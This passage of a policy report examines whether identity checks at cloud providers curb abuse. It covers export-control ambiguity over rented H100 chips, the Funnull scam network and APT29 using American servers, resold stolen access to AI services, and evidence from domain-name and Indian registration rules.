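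Export controls matter if the reseller is selling access to advanced chips outside the United States. If it rents 300 H100s in one Malaysian data center to each of ten Chinese companies, each company gets about 4.7 million TPP, which is under the limit, but together they get about 47 million. Whether anyone needs a license depends on how BIS adds up the customers, and its explanation doesn't make that clear.

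### Recent abuse of US servers

Foreign criminals were still using American clouds in 2025, in one of the best-documented cases through a reseller. In January 2025 the security company Silent Push reported that Funnull, a network serving online scammers, had used more than 1,200 internet addresses at Amazon and almost 200 at Microsoft. In May the Treasury sanctioned Funnull, by then based in the Philippines. The Treasury said Funnull bought addresses in bulk from major cloud companies worldwide and sold them to criminals, whose American victims had reported losses of more than $200 million.

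Amazon said the accounts tied to Funnull had obtained its servers by fraud and never paid for them, and that it had suspended the accounts it knew about. Its existing checks evidently didn't keep Funnull out, though they may have limited how long each account lasted. Sanctions now bar American providers from serving Funnull, much as special measures under the 2021 order could have, but a provider still has to recognize the company when it returns under another name.

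State hackers also used American servers. In August 2025 Amazon reported that it had disrupted a campaign in which APT29, a group linked to Russia's foreign intelligence service, tried to trick people into giving it access to their Microsoft accounts. Amazon isolated the affected servers on its cloud, and the hackers moved to another provider, the same pattern of quick replacement that Trump described in the 2021 order. Amazon's report is weaker evidence for identity checks, because it did not establish whether the hackers had rented the servers under false names or broken into someone else's.

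Some attackers don't need to open an account. In February 2025 Microsoft named four men it accused of using stolen customer credentials to access its cloud AI services and reselling that access. The men were in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. An identity check at sign-up would not have stopped them, because the accounts belonged to real customers. NSTAC had warned in 2023 that identity checks were unlikely to reduce abuse, and this case fits that view better than Funnull's does.

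No known published study has measured attacks before and after a cloud provider introduced identity checks. The closest evidence concerns domain names, which criminals also buy cheaply and abandon quickly. INFERMAL, a study funded by ICANN, the organization that coordinates the internet's domain names, found that strict registration requirements were associated with 63 percent less abuse. Sellers that let customers register names or create accounts automatically had about five times as much abuse as others. Making sign-up harder therefore probably deters some criminals, but the study can't show how many went to a less strict seller. A state hacking group also has more time and money to spend on a false identity than most scammers.

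India is a more direct test, because since 2022 it has required cloud and virtual server companies to keep customers' validated names and addresses for five years. In response, several companies selling virtual private networks, which hide a user's internet address, removed their servers from India. That supports the critics' warning that strict rules can drive business abroad, but the Indian government is not known to have published figures on whether attacks from rented servers fell.
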